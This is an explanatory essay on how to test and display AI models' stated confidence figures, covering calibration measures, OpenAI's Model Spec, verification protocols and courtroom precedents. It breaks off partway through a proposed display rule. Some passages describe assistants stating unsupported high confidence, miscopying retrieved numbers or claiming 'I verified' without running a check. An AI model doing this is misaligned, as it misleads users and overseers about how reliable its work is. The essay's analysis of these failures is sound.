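# Checking an AI system's stated confidence before users are shown a high figure

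## What a confidence figure claims and how it is tested

Language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, can include in their output a probability that an answer is right, called the stated confidence. For example, an assistant asked what year a bridge opened might reply "1932 (95% confident)". The model produces "95%" by the same process as "1932", and it can give a figure for any question, whether or not anything supports it. To test how reliable these figures are, researchers use methods from statistics and weather forecasting, where people have put percentages on predictions for decades. High figures, meaning 90% and above, matter most because users who see them have the least reason to check the answer.

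Taken literally, "95%" means that 95 in 100 of the answers to which the system attaches that figure should be right. A single answer can't settle whether a figure is accurate, except that one mistake rules out 100%. If the bridge did open in 1932, the outcome fits a figure of 95%, but it also fits 80% or 60%. If it opened in 1934, the answer may be one of the five in a hundred that a 95% figure allows to be wrong. A wrong answer is still some reason for suspicion, because it is four times as likely from a system that is right 80% of the time as from one that is right 95% of the time.

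Anyone who tests a confidence figure first has to decide what counts as a right answer, and on what date. In *Talking about truth with ChatGPT*, Freiberger (2025) asked ChatGPT for the capital of Equatorial Guinea and how sure it was. ChatGPT answered Malabo, with 99% confidence, and attributed the missing 1% to a planned move of the capital to Ciudad de la Paz. A presidential decree made the move official in January 2026, according to AFP's *E.Guinea relocates capital to 'city of peace'* (2026). The answer was right in November and out of date by the new year, but neither fact establishes whether 99% was the correct figure. The answer is also hard to mark because the World Bank's country overview, *Equatorial Guinea*, places the capital in Malabo in one sentence and records the decree in the next.

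### Three readings of the same number

A user may take "95%" literally, as the chance that this particular answer is right. The user could also take it to mean that the system gets 95% of questions right in general, but a system can score 95% on a test and still have only an even chance of being right on the current question. Or the user may take the figure as a measure of how strong the evidence is, based on how many sources the system consulted and how well they agreed. Strong evidence doesn't always justify a high figure, though. For example, there is excellent evidence that a fair coin lands heads half the time, and the right figure for heads is still 50%.

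Some users confuse the different meanings a confidence figure can have. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with eight American users of AI chatbots. Some described the percentage as the probability that the response was correct, others as the share of the response that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One participant thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, so she didn't need to. Several switched between interpretations within one interview. Eight interviews are too few to show how common these interpretations are.

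### The written figure and the token probability

People confuse stated confidence with token probability. A language model generates text in tokens (words or pieces of words), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Multiplying or averaging the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives a token probability, which measures how likely the model was to produce those words. Freiberger assumed that ChatGPT's "99%" was a readout of this quantity until ChatGPT replied that it was a qualitative estimate. That reply is weak evidence, because a model's description of its own workings is generated text like any other. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) offers better evidence from a comparison of written figures with the model's internal activity just after the answer. At the layer where the effect was strongest, this activity explained a further 38%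 of the variation in the written figure, beyond what summaries of the answer's token probabilities could explain.

The two numbers also measure different things. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* that token probability expresses uncertainty over ways of wording a claim, while a user wants to know how likely the claim is to be true. If a model might write "Malabo", "It's Malabo" or "The capital is Malabo", it divides its probability among the three, and each can come out low even though the model almost never names another city. One way around this is to append the word "True" to the question and answer and read off that token's probability, which does bear on the claim.

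An answer's token probability depends on the text that precedes it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) held a set of answers constant and changed only the text before them. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. It would therefore be a mistake to treat token probability as the model's true confidence and the written figure as a distorted copy of it. Both are candidate measures, and both need testing against the share of answers that turn out right. The written figure has the practical advantage of not requiring access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models often withhold.

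### Calibration, the Brier score and discrimination

A system is calibrated if its figures match its hit rate at every level. Write $p$ for the stated confidence and $y$ for the outcome, with $y = 1$ for a right answer and $y = 0$ for a wrong one. Calibration then means

$$\Pr(y = 1 \mid p = x) = x \quad \text{for every figure } x \text{ that the system gives.}$$

Overconfidence is stated confidence above accuracy, and underconfidence is the reverse. The simplest measure of either is average confidence minus average accuracy over $n$ answers, $G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)$.

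Suppose a system labels 100 answers 95% and 80 of them are right. The gap is 15 points. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, squares each miss before averaging:

$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

A lower score is better. With a label of 95%, each of the 80 right answers scores $(0.95-1)^2 = 0.0025$ and each of the 20 wrong ones scores $(0.95-0)^2 = 0.9025$, for an average of 0.1825. If the system had labelled the same answers 80%, the scores would have been 0.04 and 0.64, and the more accurate label would have lowered the average to 0.16.

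That the honest label wins is no accident of these numbers. If an answer has a true chance $q$ of being right and the system states $p$, the expected cost is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. Squaring matters here. Under a rule that charged the plain distance $|p - y|$, the system with 80 right answers would pay 0.32 for labelling them 80% and only 0.20 for labelling them 100%, so the rule would reward overstatement.

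Another common measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into bins by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ the share of them that are right and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ their average stated confidence. The system that writes 95% on everything has an ECE of 0.15. The one that writes 80% on everything has an ECE of zero.

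And yet the second system is nearly useless to someone deciding what to double-check. Twenty of its hundred answers are wrong, and all hundred carry the same label. What it lacks is discrimination, the degree to which the figures separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer carries a higher figure than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

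$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(p_{\text{right}} > p_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(p_{\text{right}} = p_{\text{wrong}}).$$

A constant figure gives 0.5, no better than a coin toss, and perfect separation gives 1. Four ways of labelling the same 100 answers, 80 of them right, show how the measures diverge:

| Labels | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on every answer | 0.15 | 0.1825 | 0.5 |
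| 80% on every answer | 0 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| 95% on 80 answers (76 right), 20% on the other 20 (4 right) | 0 | 0.07 | 0.875 |
| 99% on those 80 answers, 60% on those 20 | 0.112 | 0.103 | 0.875 |

The Brier score responds to calibration and to discrimination together. A split that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits to the meteorologist Allan Murphy makes this exact. Group the answers by stated figure, so that $n_k$ answers carry the figure $p_k$ and a share $\bar{y}_k$ of them are right, and let $\bar{y}$ be the overall accuracy. Then

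$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-\bar{y}_k)^2}_{\text{miscalibration}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(\bar{y}_k-\bar{y})^2}_{\text{discrimination}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

For the flat 95% label this is $0.0225 - 0 + 0.16$, and for the labels of 95% and 20% it is $0 - 0.09 + 0.16$. The uncertainty term is the score a system would get by always stating its overall accuracy. A system that scores above it, as the flat 95% does, would do better to state that one figure. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (Bröcker, 2008) extended the split to forecasts with any finite number of possible outcomes.

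This term also makes raw Brier scores hard to compare across tests. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *Confidence Bench* that random guessing on four-option questions scores 0.1875 when the stated confidence is 25% for each guess. The system that always states 95% and is right four times in five scores only slightly better.

Ferrer and Ramos (2024), in *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, argue that calibration should play no part in judging how good a system's probabilities are, and should serve only to diagnose a fault that developers can then fix. The table's last row is the kind of case they have in mind, because its labels are badly calibrated but still get a better Brier score than the flat 80% label. A user who double-checks everything under 70% would catch 16 of the 20 errors with these labels and none with the flat one. Their argument seems right for choosing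 between systems, but it is less persuasive as a rule for what to show people. The answers labelled 60% in that row are right one time in five, and a user who accepts anything better than even odds would accept all of them. A reader looking at a single answer can't correct the label without the test data a developer would have.

### Why the grouping matters

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers into bins by confidence because a single answer is either right or wrong, so it has no accuracy rate to compare with a stated 95%. The result depends on how the answers are grouped. Suppose a system gives 50 answers a confidence of 91% and all are right, and gives another 50 a confidence of 99% and 45 are right. With ten bins of equal width, all 100 answers fall in the top bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 95%, so the ECE is zero. With twenty bins, the two sets fall in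 separate bins, each with a nine-point gap between confidence and accuracy, and the ECE is 0.09. This matters a good deal for high figures because ten bins is a common choice, and it puts everything above 90% in one bin.

Real data show the same effect, though it is usually less pronounced. In an example in *Calibrate* (2022), a model looks well calibrated with bins that hold equal numbers of answers, but poorly calibrated between 0.5 and 0.9 with bins of equal width. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) attributes part of the effect to models often writing the same few round numbers, such as 90, 95 and 100, so that shifting a bin's edge moves a large block of answers at once. In that paper, going from ten bins to twenty changed the ECE by up to about 13%. The choice of bins doesn't always change which figures come out worse. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports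 an ECE of 0.133 with five bins and 0.156 with twenty for the same figures, but the original figures were worse than both corrected versions under every binning rule tried.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that when accuracy is high, a system that writes a high figure on everything gets a deceptively low expected calibration error (ECE). More careful binning does not fix this. A system that is right 97% of the time and always writes 99% has an ECE of 0.02, but its figures don't help users tell which 3% of its answers are wrong.

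The Brier score needs no bins because it compares each confidence figure with the outcome of its own answer, then averages the results. Regrouping the 91% and 99% answers therefore leaves their score at 0.053. Grouping returns when someone wants to measure how much of the score is due to miscalibration. Ferrer and Ramos suggest fitting a correction on separate data and measuring how far the score falls. Correcting the flat 95% label to 80% lowers its score by 0.0225. Replacing raw figures with fitted ones in this way is called recalibration.

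The Brier score is less useful for high figures because it penalizes errors in confidence only lightly near the extremes. A system that states 99% confidence in answers that are right 95% of the time makes five times as many errors as that figure implies, yet the overstatement adds only 0.0016 to its score, about 3%. The logarithmic score, another proper rule, assigns a penalty of $-\ln p$ to a right answer and $-\ln(1-p)$ to a wrong one. Under this rule, the same overstatement adds about 21%, and a single wrong answer at 100% makes the score infinite. Ferrer and Ramos prefer the logarithmic score for high-stakes uses for this reason.

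All these measures require a set of answers that someone has marked right or wrong, and the company running an assistant often has none for the question a user has just typed. It still needs a display rule to decide whether the user sees the figure, a changed one or none. Some would have the assistant give a figure only when the user asks for one. Some would block any figure that no check supports. A check here is any test, of the whole system or of the single answer, that could show the figure to be wrong. Others would keep the figures and train or recalibrate the system until answers labelled 95% are right 95 times in 100.

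## The case for giving no figure unless someone asks

The simplest display rule is to leave the number out unless someone asks for it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company's models should behave, states this rule most clearly. In the version of 27 October 2025, OpenAI tells the assistant to express uncertainty in conversational language. The assistant should avoid percentages and confidence intervals (ranges meant to contain the true value with a stated probability) unless the user or the developer (a customer who builds products on OpenAI's models) explicitly requests them. An assistant following this rule would give the bridge's date as "1932" or "I think it was 1932".

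OpenAI's sample phrases include "I don't know" for when an assistant has no leading guess, "I think" or "It might be" for when its guess has a decent chance of being wrong, and "If my information is up to date" for when the source of the doubt matters. A phrase that names the source of the doubt can be more useful than a percentage. In ChatGPT's answer about the capital of Equatorial Guinea, a reader could do little with the 99% figure but could look up the planned move that the answer mentioned.

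OpenAI ranks the instructions in the Spec by authority and gives the whole passage on uncertainty the lowest rank, "guideline", which context alone can override. For example, a user who asks the assistant to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. But the sentence on percentages requires an explicit request, which is stricter than its rank implies. It's therefore unclear what the assistant should do when a user is filling in a column of probabilities but hasn't explicitly asked for one.

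OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since, most recently on 29 October 2026. The new version asks models to be transparent about what they know and do not know, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. OpenAI also adjusted some behavioural defaults and retired most of its detailed style guidance, according to the company's own notes, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*. Neither that note nor the one for the August revision in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* mentions percentages, so it is unclear from them whether the 2025 sentence is still in the Spec. Because it is a rule about how to phrase doubt, OpenAI could have removed it with the style guidance. But Mowshowitz (2026), working from a comparison of the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

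### When to voice doubt

OpenAI's rule of thumb is that the assistant should communicate uncertainty whenever doing so would, or should, influence what the user does. The greater the uncertainty, and the more harm a wrong answer could cause, the more explicit the assistant should be. OpenAI also ranks the possible outcomes. The table gives its order, from best to worst, with scores invented here to show what the order implies:

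| Outcome | Score, everyday question | Score, costly mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Confident right answer | 3 | 3 |
| Hedged right answer | 2 | 2 |
| No answer | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong answer | −2 | −2 |
| Confident wrong answer | −11 | −101 |

Let $q$ be the chance that the answer is right. On an everyday question, a confident answer has an expected score of $3q - 11(1-q)$ and a hedged one $2q - 2(1-q)$. The confident answer does better when $q$ is above 0.9, and the hedged answer beats silence when $q$ is above 0.5. In general, with scores $s_1$ to $s_5$ from best to worst, confidence beats hedging when

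$$q > \frac{s_4 - s_5}{(s_1 - s_2) + (s_4 - s_5)}.$$

For the more serious mistake, the threshold rises from 0.9 to 0.99. This fits OpenAI's advice to be more explicit about doubt when the stakes are high, but OpenAI's ranking of outcomes isn't enough to set a threshold because it doesn't specify how much better one outcome is than another.

An assistant that follows the ranking therefore needs some estimate of $q$, even if it never prints one. Leaving out percentages spares the user a doubtful number but doesn't improve the estimate. If the estimate is poor, the assistant can still misjudge which answers should begin with "I think".

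Many tests of language models reward guessing. *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025) describes the traditional scoring, in which a right answer earns a point while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A developer who trains or selects models by such scores favours confident guesses, which OpenAI ranks last when they are wrong.

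In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes the values and behaviour Anthropic intends for its Claude models, the company generally favours good judgment over strict rules, because rules often fail to anticipate every situation. It wants Claude to be honest, but it also objects to "hedge-everything" help. It worries that training on a narrow rule can have broad effects. For example, a model taught always to recommend professional help might learn that its job is to protect itself from blame. A model trained to hedge could plausibly learn the same thing.

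Under this approach, Claude would normally judge whether to give a number, a phrase or a plain answer. But Anthropic accepts that clear rules make sense where errors are severe enough, or where there is reason to doubt the model's judgment. Both conditions can hold for a confidence figure on a medical or legal answer, so Anthropic's reasoning leaves room for a fixed rule there. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists communicating uncertainty well among the skills that trust will increasingly depend on and that explicit rules may never fully capture.

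### Whether OpenAI's models follow the Spec

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026), published in March 2026, reports OpenAI's first full test of how well its models follow the Spec. The test used 596 prompts covering 225 points in the document. GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale of 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. GPT-5 Thinking, which did the grading, scored highest at 89%.

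Honesty and transparency is the closest to the handling of uncertainty among the improvements that Guo and Wolfe list. Their overall rates can't show how often a model volunteers a percentage. The test could hardly measure that precisely with fewer than three prompts per point on average, and they describe it themselves as a low-resolution view. A grader that reads one response at a time can see whether it contains a percentage, but it can't find out whether answers that begin "I think" are right less often than answers without the phrase. That takes many answers marked right or wrong, as checking stated figures does.

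### A number suggests a measurement

OpenAI's passage on uncertainty offers little reason for avoiding percentages beyond a preference for natural language. A better reason is that people usually get percentages from someone who has counted something. A doctor who quotes a 95% success rate for an operation is relying on records of past patients, and a forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain can check what happened on other days with that forecast. A user who sees "95% confident" beside an answer may reasonably assume that somebody has tested the assistant on similar questions and found it right 19 times in 20.

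When an AI system says it is 95% confident, users may assume that someone has measured how often it is right. Usually nobody has, so the figure can mislead them about where it came from, even when it happens to be close to the truth. Users can't spot this, because an invented 95% looks exactly like a measured one. "I think it was 1932" makes a smaller claim, since a colleague might say it without having tracked how often they're right, and nobody would take it for a test result.

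Words can also suit the quality of the evidence better than a figure does. If the evidence supports only a chance between 75% and 95%, writing "87%" gives more precision than the evidence justifies.

Published guidance for interface designers also supports leaving the figure out. A 2025 paper on human-AI design standards collects advice to know what confidence values mean before presenting them, and to prefer categories or suggested actions to raw values. For instance, an app that identifies mushrooms could show "ask an expert before eating this" instead of 83%, which a user could take as good enough. The suggested action accounts for the fact that a mistake could be fatal, which a user shown only the percentage would have to work out.

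The advice to know what the values mean also limits the case for silence, which is strong only while measurements of the assistant's accuracy are missing or don't apply to the question at hand. Suppose a developer has tested the assistant on thousands of similar questions, and answers labelled 95% were right about 95% of the time. The figure is then based on a measurement, and withholding it deprives the user of useful information.

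### Words are vague too

Vague words can separate good answers from bad ones even when readers disagree about how much confidence the words convey. Critics can fairly object that one reader may take "likely" to mean 60% and another 90%, which makes it no clearer than an unsupported number. But the system described earlier labelled 80 answers 95% and the other 20 answers 20%. If it instead stated the first group plainly and put "I think" before the second, its AUROC would still be 0.875, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked.

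Without a figure, users can't tell from the wording whether an assistant's plain answers are right 95% of the time or 80%. Nor can anyone show that the wording is overconfident until the developer commits to how often a plain answer should be right. This benefits the developer, because outsiders can run a test to refute a stated 95% if the answers are right only 80% of the time, but they can't refute "I think" that way.

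This problem is worst for high figures. OpenAI's sample phrases don't distinguish a 90% chance of being right from a 99% chance, so an assistant might well use the same wording for both, though the first means ten errors in a hundred answers and the second means one. The difference hardly matters for a film's release date, but a user might double-check a drug dose at 90% and not at 99%. OpenAI's rule of thumb implies that the assistant should convey any doubt that would change what the user does, which here conflicts with the default against numbers. Better wording would resolve some of these cases. For example, "Check this dose against the package leaflet" is probably more useful than either percentage.

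### The exception for requests

Giving a figure when someone asks is harder to defend than giving none by default. People are likely to ask when they are about to rely on the answer, but their asking doesn't mean anyone has checked the figure. An unchecked 95% then reaches them when it can do the most damage. When Freiberger asked ChatGPT how sure it was, it answered 99%, although the question wasn't clearly a request for a number and "fairly sure" would have answered it.

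Figures shown only on request could also be less accurate than average. Take again the system that writes 95% on every answer and is right on 80 out of 100, a gap of 15 points. Suppose users ask for a figure only on ten answers they already doubt, and five of those are right. Coverage, the share of answers shown with a figure, falls to 10%, and the gap on those answers rises to 45 points. The rule still helps by reducing the number of wrong answers shown with a high figure from 20 to five, but each figure a user sees deserves less trust than before. In real use, the gap would depend on when people ask, and it could shrink if they ask mostly out of curiosity about easy questions.

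If a developer instructs the model to add a percentage to every reply, that counts as an explicit request, so the exception applies and all of the product's users see figures they didn't ask for. OpenAI also notes that the Spec describes the model and not the entire product. A confidence badge that other software adds beside the answer would seem to fall outside the rule, although users could misread it in the same way.

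Supporters of the exception can argue that refusing a direct request would be worse. OpenAI wants to let users use the tool as they see fit, as far as is safe. It also considers deliberately withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding a lie of omission, and even a rough estimate could be such information. These are good reasons to answer the question, but they don't justify giving a number without a caveat. The assistant could reply, "Roughly nine in ten, but that is an impression and I have no test results to support it." Such a caveat seems to be in the spirit of the Spec, since OpenAI already expects the assistant to be forthright about its knowledge and confidence, but the sentence on percentages doesn't require one.

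A caveat might not be enough, because a user who assumes that a confident system has already double-checked may read "nine in ten" and skip the rest. One of the people Warren and colleagues interviewed made that assumption. Anyone who expects this to be common has reason to prefer a rule that makes the figure depend on a check, whether or not the user asks for a figure.

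## The case for blocking a figure that no check supports

Under a blocking rule, the software that displays an assistant's answers hides any confidence figure that no recorded check supports, even if the user asks how sure the assistant is. It shows figures backed by good test results whether or not the user asked for them.

Blocking unsupported figures can be justified even if most of them are accurate, because showing an inaccurate figure can do more harm than hiding an accurate one. A user who isn't shown an accurate 95% may spend a few minutes checking a correct answer, while a user who is shown an inaccurate 95% may skip a check that would have caught an error. Suppose showing an inaccurate figure does nine times as much harm as showing an accurate one does good. Unsupported figures are then worth showing only if more than nine in ten of them are accurate, and without a check nobody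 knows whether they are.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

The closest thing to a worked-out blocking rule covers ordinary data, such as growth rates and drug doses. *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a protocol for numbers that a language model takes from a database. Solatorio, who works at the World Bank, is concerned that a model can retrieve the right value and then write a different one. For example, the Bank puts the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 at 5.7%, but a model that has just retrieved that value might still write 6%.

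When a user asks for the growth rate, the software fetches it as a claim, a record that holds an identifier, the indicator, country, year, value and unit, and details such as the dataset's version. The model then writes its answer and wraps each number in a tag with the identifier of the claim it came from. A separate program, the verifier, looks up the identifier and compares the number in the answer with the value in the claim.

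How closely they have to match depends on a policy that the application or the data provider declares in advance. The policy can demand exact equality, allow rounding to a set number of decimal places, or accept equivalent units, such as "5K" for 5,000. It can also allow a tolerance if the model adds a word like "about". With $v$ for the number the model wrote and $v^*$ for the value in the claim, the tolerance rule is

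$$|v - v^*| \le \max(\delta,\ \rho\,|v^*|),$$

where $\delta$ is a fixed margin and $\rho$ a proportional one. Solatorio suggests exact equality for drug doses and one decimal place for growth rates. In his demonstration the database returned 5.69201612823412, the model wrote 5.69, and a verifier set to exact equality attached a warning. Loose policies have the opposite problem. Under his formula for rounding to whole numbers, 6.4 would pass as a match for 5.7, because both round to 6.

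A number that passes the comparison appears with a "verified" mark and its source. One that fails gets a warning, and one without a tag appears unmarked. Every number therefore counts as unverified until a comparison succeeds, which engineers call failing closed. The verifier runs outside the model, so the model cannot verify a number by writing "verified" or a tick in its answer.

Solatorio proves that no number can get the mark without a matching claim, but this guarantees less than the word "verified" suggests. The verifier compares numbers and doesn't check the sentence around them. If a model put the Philippines' 5.7% into a sentence about Indonesia and kept the Philippine tag, the number would pass. An error in the database would pass too. Solatorio acknowledges that the mark shows only that a number agrees with its source, not that the source is true or the reasoning sound.

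### What carries over to a confidence figure

A model can write "95% confident" regardless of the evidence, so a program outside the model should decide whether the user sees that figure. The program should block the figure by default if no check supports it, and the policy should be set before anyone looks at the number.

A stated confidence cannot be checked against a published value in the way a growth rate can. The World Bank publishes a growth rate for 2024, but no database holds the probability that "1932" is the right year for a bridge. Knowing that the answer is right does not confirm the figure either, because a right answer is consistent with both 95% and 60%. The closest substitute is the share of right answers among tested answers that carried the same figure. This share provides an estimate rather than an exact match, and its margin of error depends on the number of answers tested.

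It also requires someone to choose which tested answers the new one resembles. Suppose an assistant labelled all its test answers 95% and was right on 95% of the history questions and 70% of the engineering questions. The opening date of a bridge could count as either history or engineering, but the test supports the 95% figure only if it counts as history. A developer who wants to show more figures will be tempted to choose history. Solatorio's verifier requires no such choice, because the tag on a growth rate names a single claim.

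Even when a figure passes the check, "verified" can only mean that answers of this kind were correct about as often as the figure states when this model was tested. That guarantee ends when the developer replaces the model.

Blocking unverified numbers is stricter than Solatorio's protocol, which leaves them on the screen and relies on readers to treat a missing verification mark as a warning. That makes sense for a growth rate, which a reader can look up. But nobody can look up the chance that a particular answer is right, so users have no way to check an unmarked 95%, and supporters of blocking would remove it.

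### Claims to have checked

An assistant can also overstate its case in words. Microsoft's *Define system-level behavior*, a guide for people who design AI agents, recommends telling the agent not to say "I checked", "I confirmed" or "I verified" unless a tool call (a request to another program, such as a search engine) returned the result. Otherwise the agent should write "Based on the input you shared". Microsoft tells reviewers to treat a breach as a failure even if the response sounds helpful.

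A rule that blocks unsupported confidence figures also needs to bar the assistant from claiming checks it didn't run. An assistant that can't show "95%" could still write "I've verified this", which many users would take as the stronger claim. False claims of this kind are fairly easy to find, because a reviewer can search the agent's log for the tool call that would have run the check.

Microsoft puts the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any conversation, so compliance depends on the model. Solatorio's verifier works regardless of what the model writes. A tool call can also return a result barely related to the answer, such as a page about a different bridge with the same name. Even a lookup that finds the right page supports the statement "the county's records give 1932", but not the figure "95%" until someone has counted how often answers that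 pass such a lookup are right.

### Screening a model before trusting any of its figures

Some models give nearly the same confidence figure for every answer, so their figures are useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. The Validity Rating Scale is a quick screen for such models. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) borrows the idea from clinical personality tests, which include scales for spotting people who answer "true" to every item. Psychologists check those scales before they interpret the rest of the test.

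The screen needs a set of marked answers and a cut point, such as 90%. Figures at or above the cut count as high and the rest as low. From these Cacioli computes three quantities:

| Quantity | Definition | Invalid when |
|---|---|---|
| $L$ | share of wrong answers with a high figure | $L \ge 0.95$, and the lower end of its 95% interval is above 0.90 |
| $F_p$ | share of right answers with a low figure | $F_p \ge 0.50$, and the lower end of its interval is above 0.40 |
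| $\mathrm{RBS}$ | $F_p - (1 - L)$ | $\mathrm{RBS} > 0$, and its interval excludes zero |

A positive RBS means that the model gives low confidence figures more often on right answers than on wrong ones, the reverse of what it should do. A model is rated Indeterminate if a quantity crosses its threshold but there are too few data to confirm it. It is rated Valid only if no quantity crosses its threshold and the whole interval for RBS lies below zero.

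The earlier system labelled 80 answers 95% (76 of them right) and 20 answers 20% (4 right). With a cut at 90%, $L$ is 4/20, or 0.2, $F_p$ is 4/80, or 0.05, and RBS is −0.75, so the system is Valid. If it had labelled all 100 answers 95%, $L$ would be 1, but the verdict would be only Indeterminate, because 20 wrong answers are too few to confirm that result.

If the labels were 99% and 60% instead, the same answers would fall on the same sides of the cut. The system would still be rated Valid, even though its "60%" answers are right only one time in five. The screen can therefore give a developer reason to block a model's figures, but passing it is not evidence that a particular figure is accurate.

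Small models did badly in Cacioli (2026), *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*. The study put 524 trivia questions to seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and asked them to state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. On average, the models stated at least 95% confidence in 91.7% of their answers. All seven were classified as Invalid, and two never stated a confidence below 50%.

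That verdict is weaker evidence against high figures than it seems, because Cacioli used an older version of the screen with the cut at 50%. In the corrected version, from November 2026, 24 of the 33 models that answered up to 1,500 exam questions were Invalid with a cut at 50%, but 28 or 29 were Valid with cuts between 90% and 95%. The study of small models also relied on an earlier validation of the screen, which Cacioli has since dropped because it was close to circular. Neither problem affects the finding that figures crowd at the top of the scale.

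Some small models fail at every cut. Google's Gemma 3 1B wrote exactly 100 on 96% of the exam questions, and its figures separated right from wrong answers no better than chance (AUROC 0.498). It was Valid at none of the six cuts that Cacioli tried. Even a pass can mean little, since the larger Gemma 3 12B was Valid with a cut at 95% although its AUROC was only 0.505.

Cacioli recommends choosing one cutoff in advance, ideally the threshold the product will use, and screening the model with the product's own prompt and task. A model's rating can depend on how it is asked for its confidence. When Cacioli asked DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, to keep or withdraw each answer, it withdrew 95% of its correct ones and was rated Invalid, but it was rated Valid at a 90% cutoff when it gave percentages instead.

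Test records can contain confidence figures that the model never gave. The corrections to the screen showed that, for one model, 980 of the 1,500 "confidence" values were a default of 50 that the software had filled in when it found no figure.

### Precedents in climate science, courtrooms and advertising

Several other institutions let an expert or a company state a probability only if evidence supports it.

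In 2010, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, told its authors to match the form of a statement to what scientists know (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*). If scientists understand a process poorly or can't measure it, authors describe the evidence and how far experts agree, and assign no level of confidence. If scientists know only the direction or rough size of a change, authors may add a level of confidence in words, from "very low" to "very high". Authors may give probabilities only once they can support a range or a likelihood.

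The authors must always give a "traceable account" of how they weighed the evidence. They also may not use "about as likely as not", which means a probability of 33% to 66%, to say that they don't know. An assistant with no basis for a figure shouldn't write 50% either.

The IPCC accepts expert judgment as a basis for a probability, so it is only a partial precedent for requiring a tested hit rate. Critics of blocking could ask why a model's judgment shouldn't count too. The best reply is that other scientists can examine and dispute a traceable account of the experts' judgment, whereas a model's explanation of its own figure may have little to do with how it produced that figure.

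American forensic rules come closer to a blocking rule. The Department of Justice's *Uniform Language for Testimony and Reports for the Forensic Latent Print Discipline* (2020) allows the department's fingerprint examiners to give a numerical probability only on the basis of "relevant and appropriate data". They may not claim 100% certainty that two prints came from the same source. In a 2016 draft, the department had proposed to bar numerical certainty altogether, but the 2018 edition replaced that ban with a condition. A blocking rule likewise sets a condition for giving figures rather than banning them all.

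Examiners may still report a "source identification", which the department defines as an opinion that the chance of a different source is so small as to be negligible. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Forensics, Justice, and the Case for Science-Based Decision Making* welcomes the ban on phrases like "100% certain" but objects that experts may still report that they know the source. Software that deleted "99%" but left "this is definitely right" would also still let a claim of certainty through.

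A 2023 amendment to the federal rule on expert witnesses clarified that the trial judge should make sure an expert doesn't overstate what the method supports, according to the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025). The side that offers the testimony has the burden of proof. The committee behind the amendment added that forensic experts should avoid claims of "one hundred percent certainty" if their method is subjective, a comment quoted in the Federalist Society's *A Brief Guide to the 2023 Amendments*. As with Solatorio's verifier, the party making the claim doesn't decide whether it is allowed.

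Workado, an Arizona company, advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose text, according to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). In its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2025), the FTC alleges that the tool fell short because its underlying model was trained to classify academic writing, while customers submitted marketing copy.

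Workado settled without admitting or denying the charges. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 bars it from making claims about how well its detectors work unless it has competent and reliable evidence when it makes or repeats them. The 98% was a claim about a product, so the order sets no rule for the confidence attached to a single answer. But a display rule has to catch the same kind of mismatch between what was tested and what the figure is used for, since a test on academic text is weak evidence about marketing copy.

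The order also requires Workado to keep records, including the test protocol and the reasons for it, the data and their sources, the steps that keep training and test data separate, and the reasons for thinking that the test data suit the expected use. Two advocacy groups asked for mandatory third-party testing, but the FTC declined because it considered the order's existing terms sufficient protection.

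### A display rule, written out

A blocking rule for an assistant could draw on all of these and run as follows:

1. The display software removes every confidence figure from the model's answer, whatever its size, and stores it where testers can see it and users can't.
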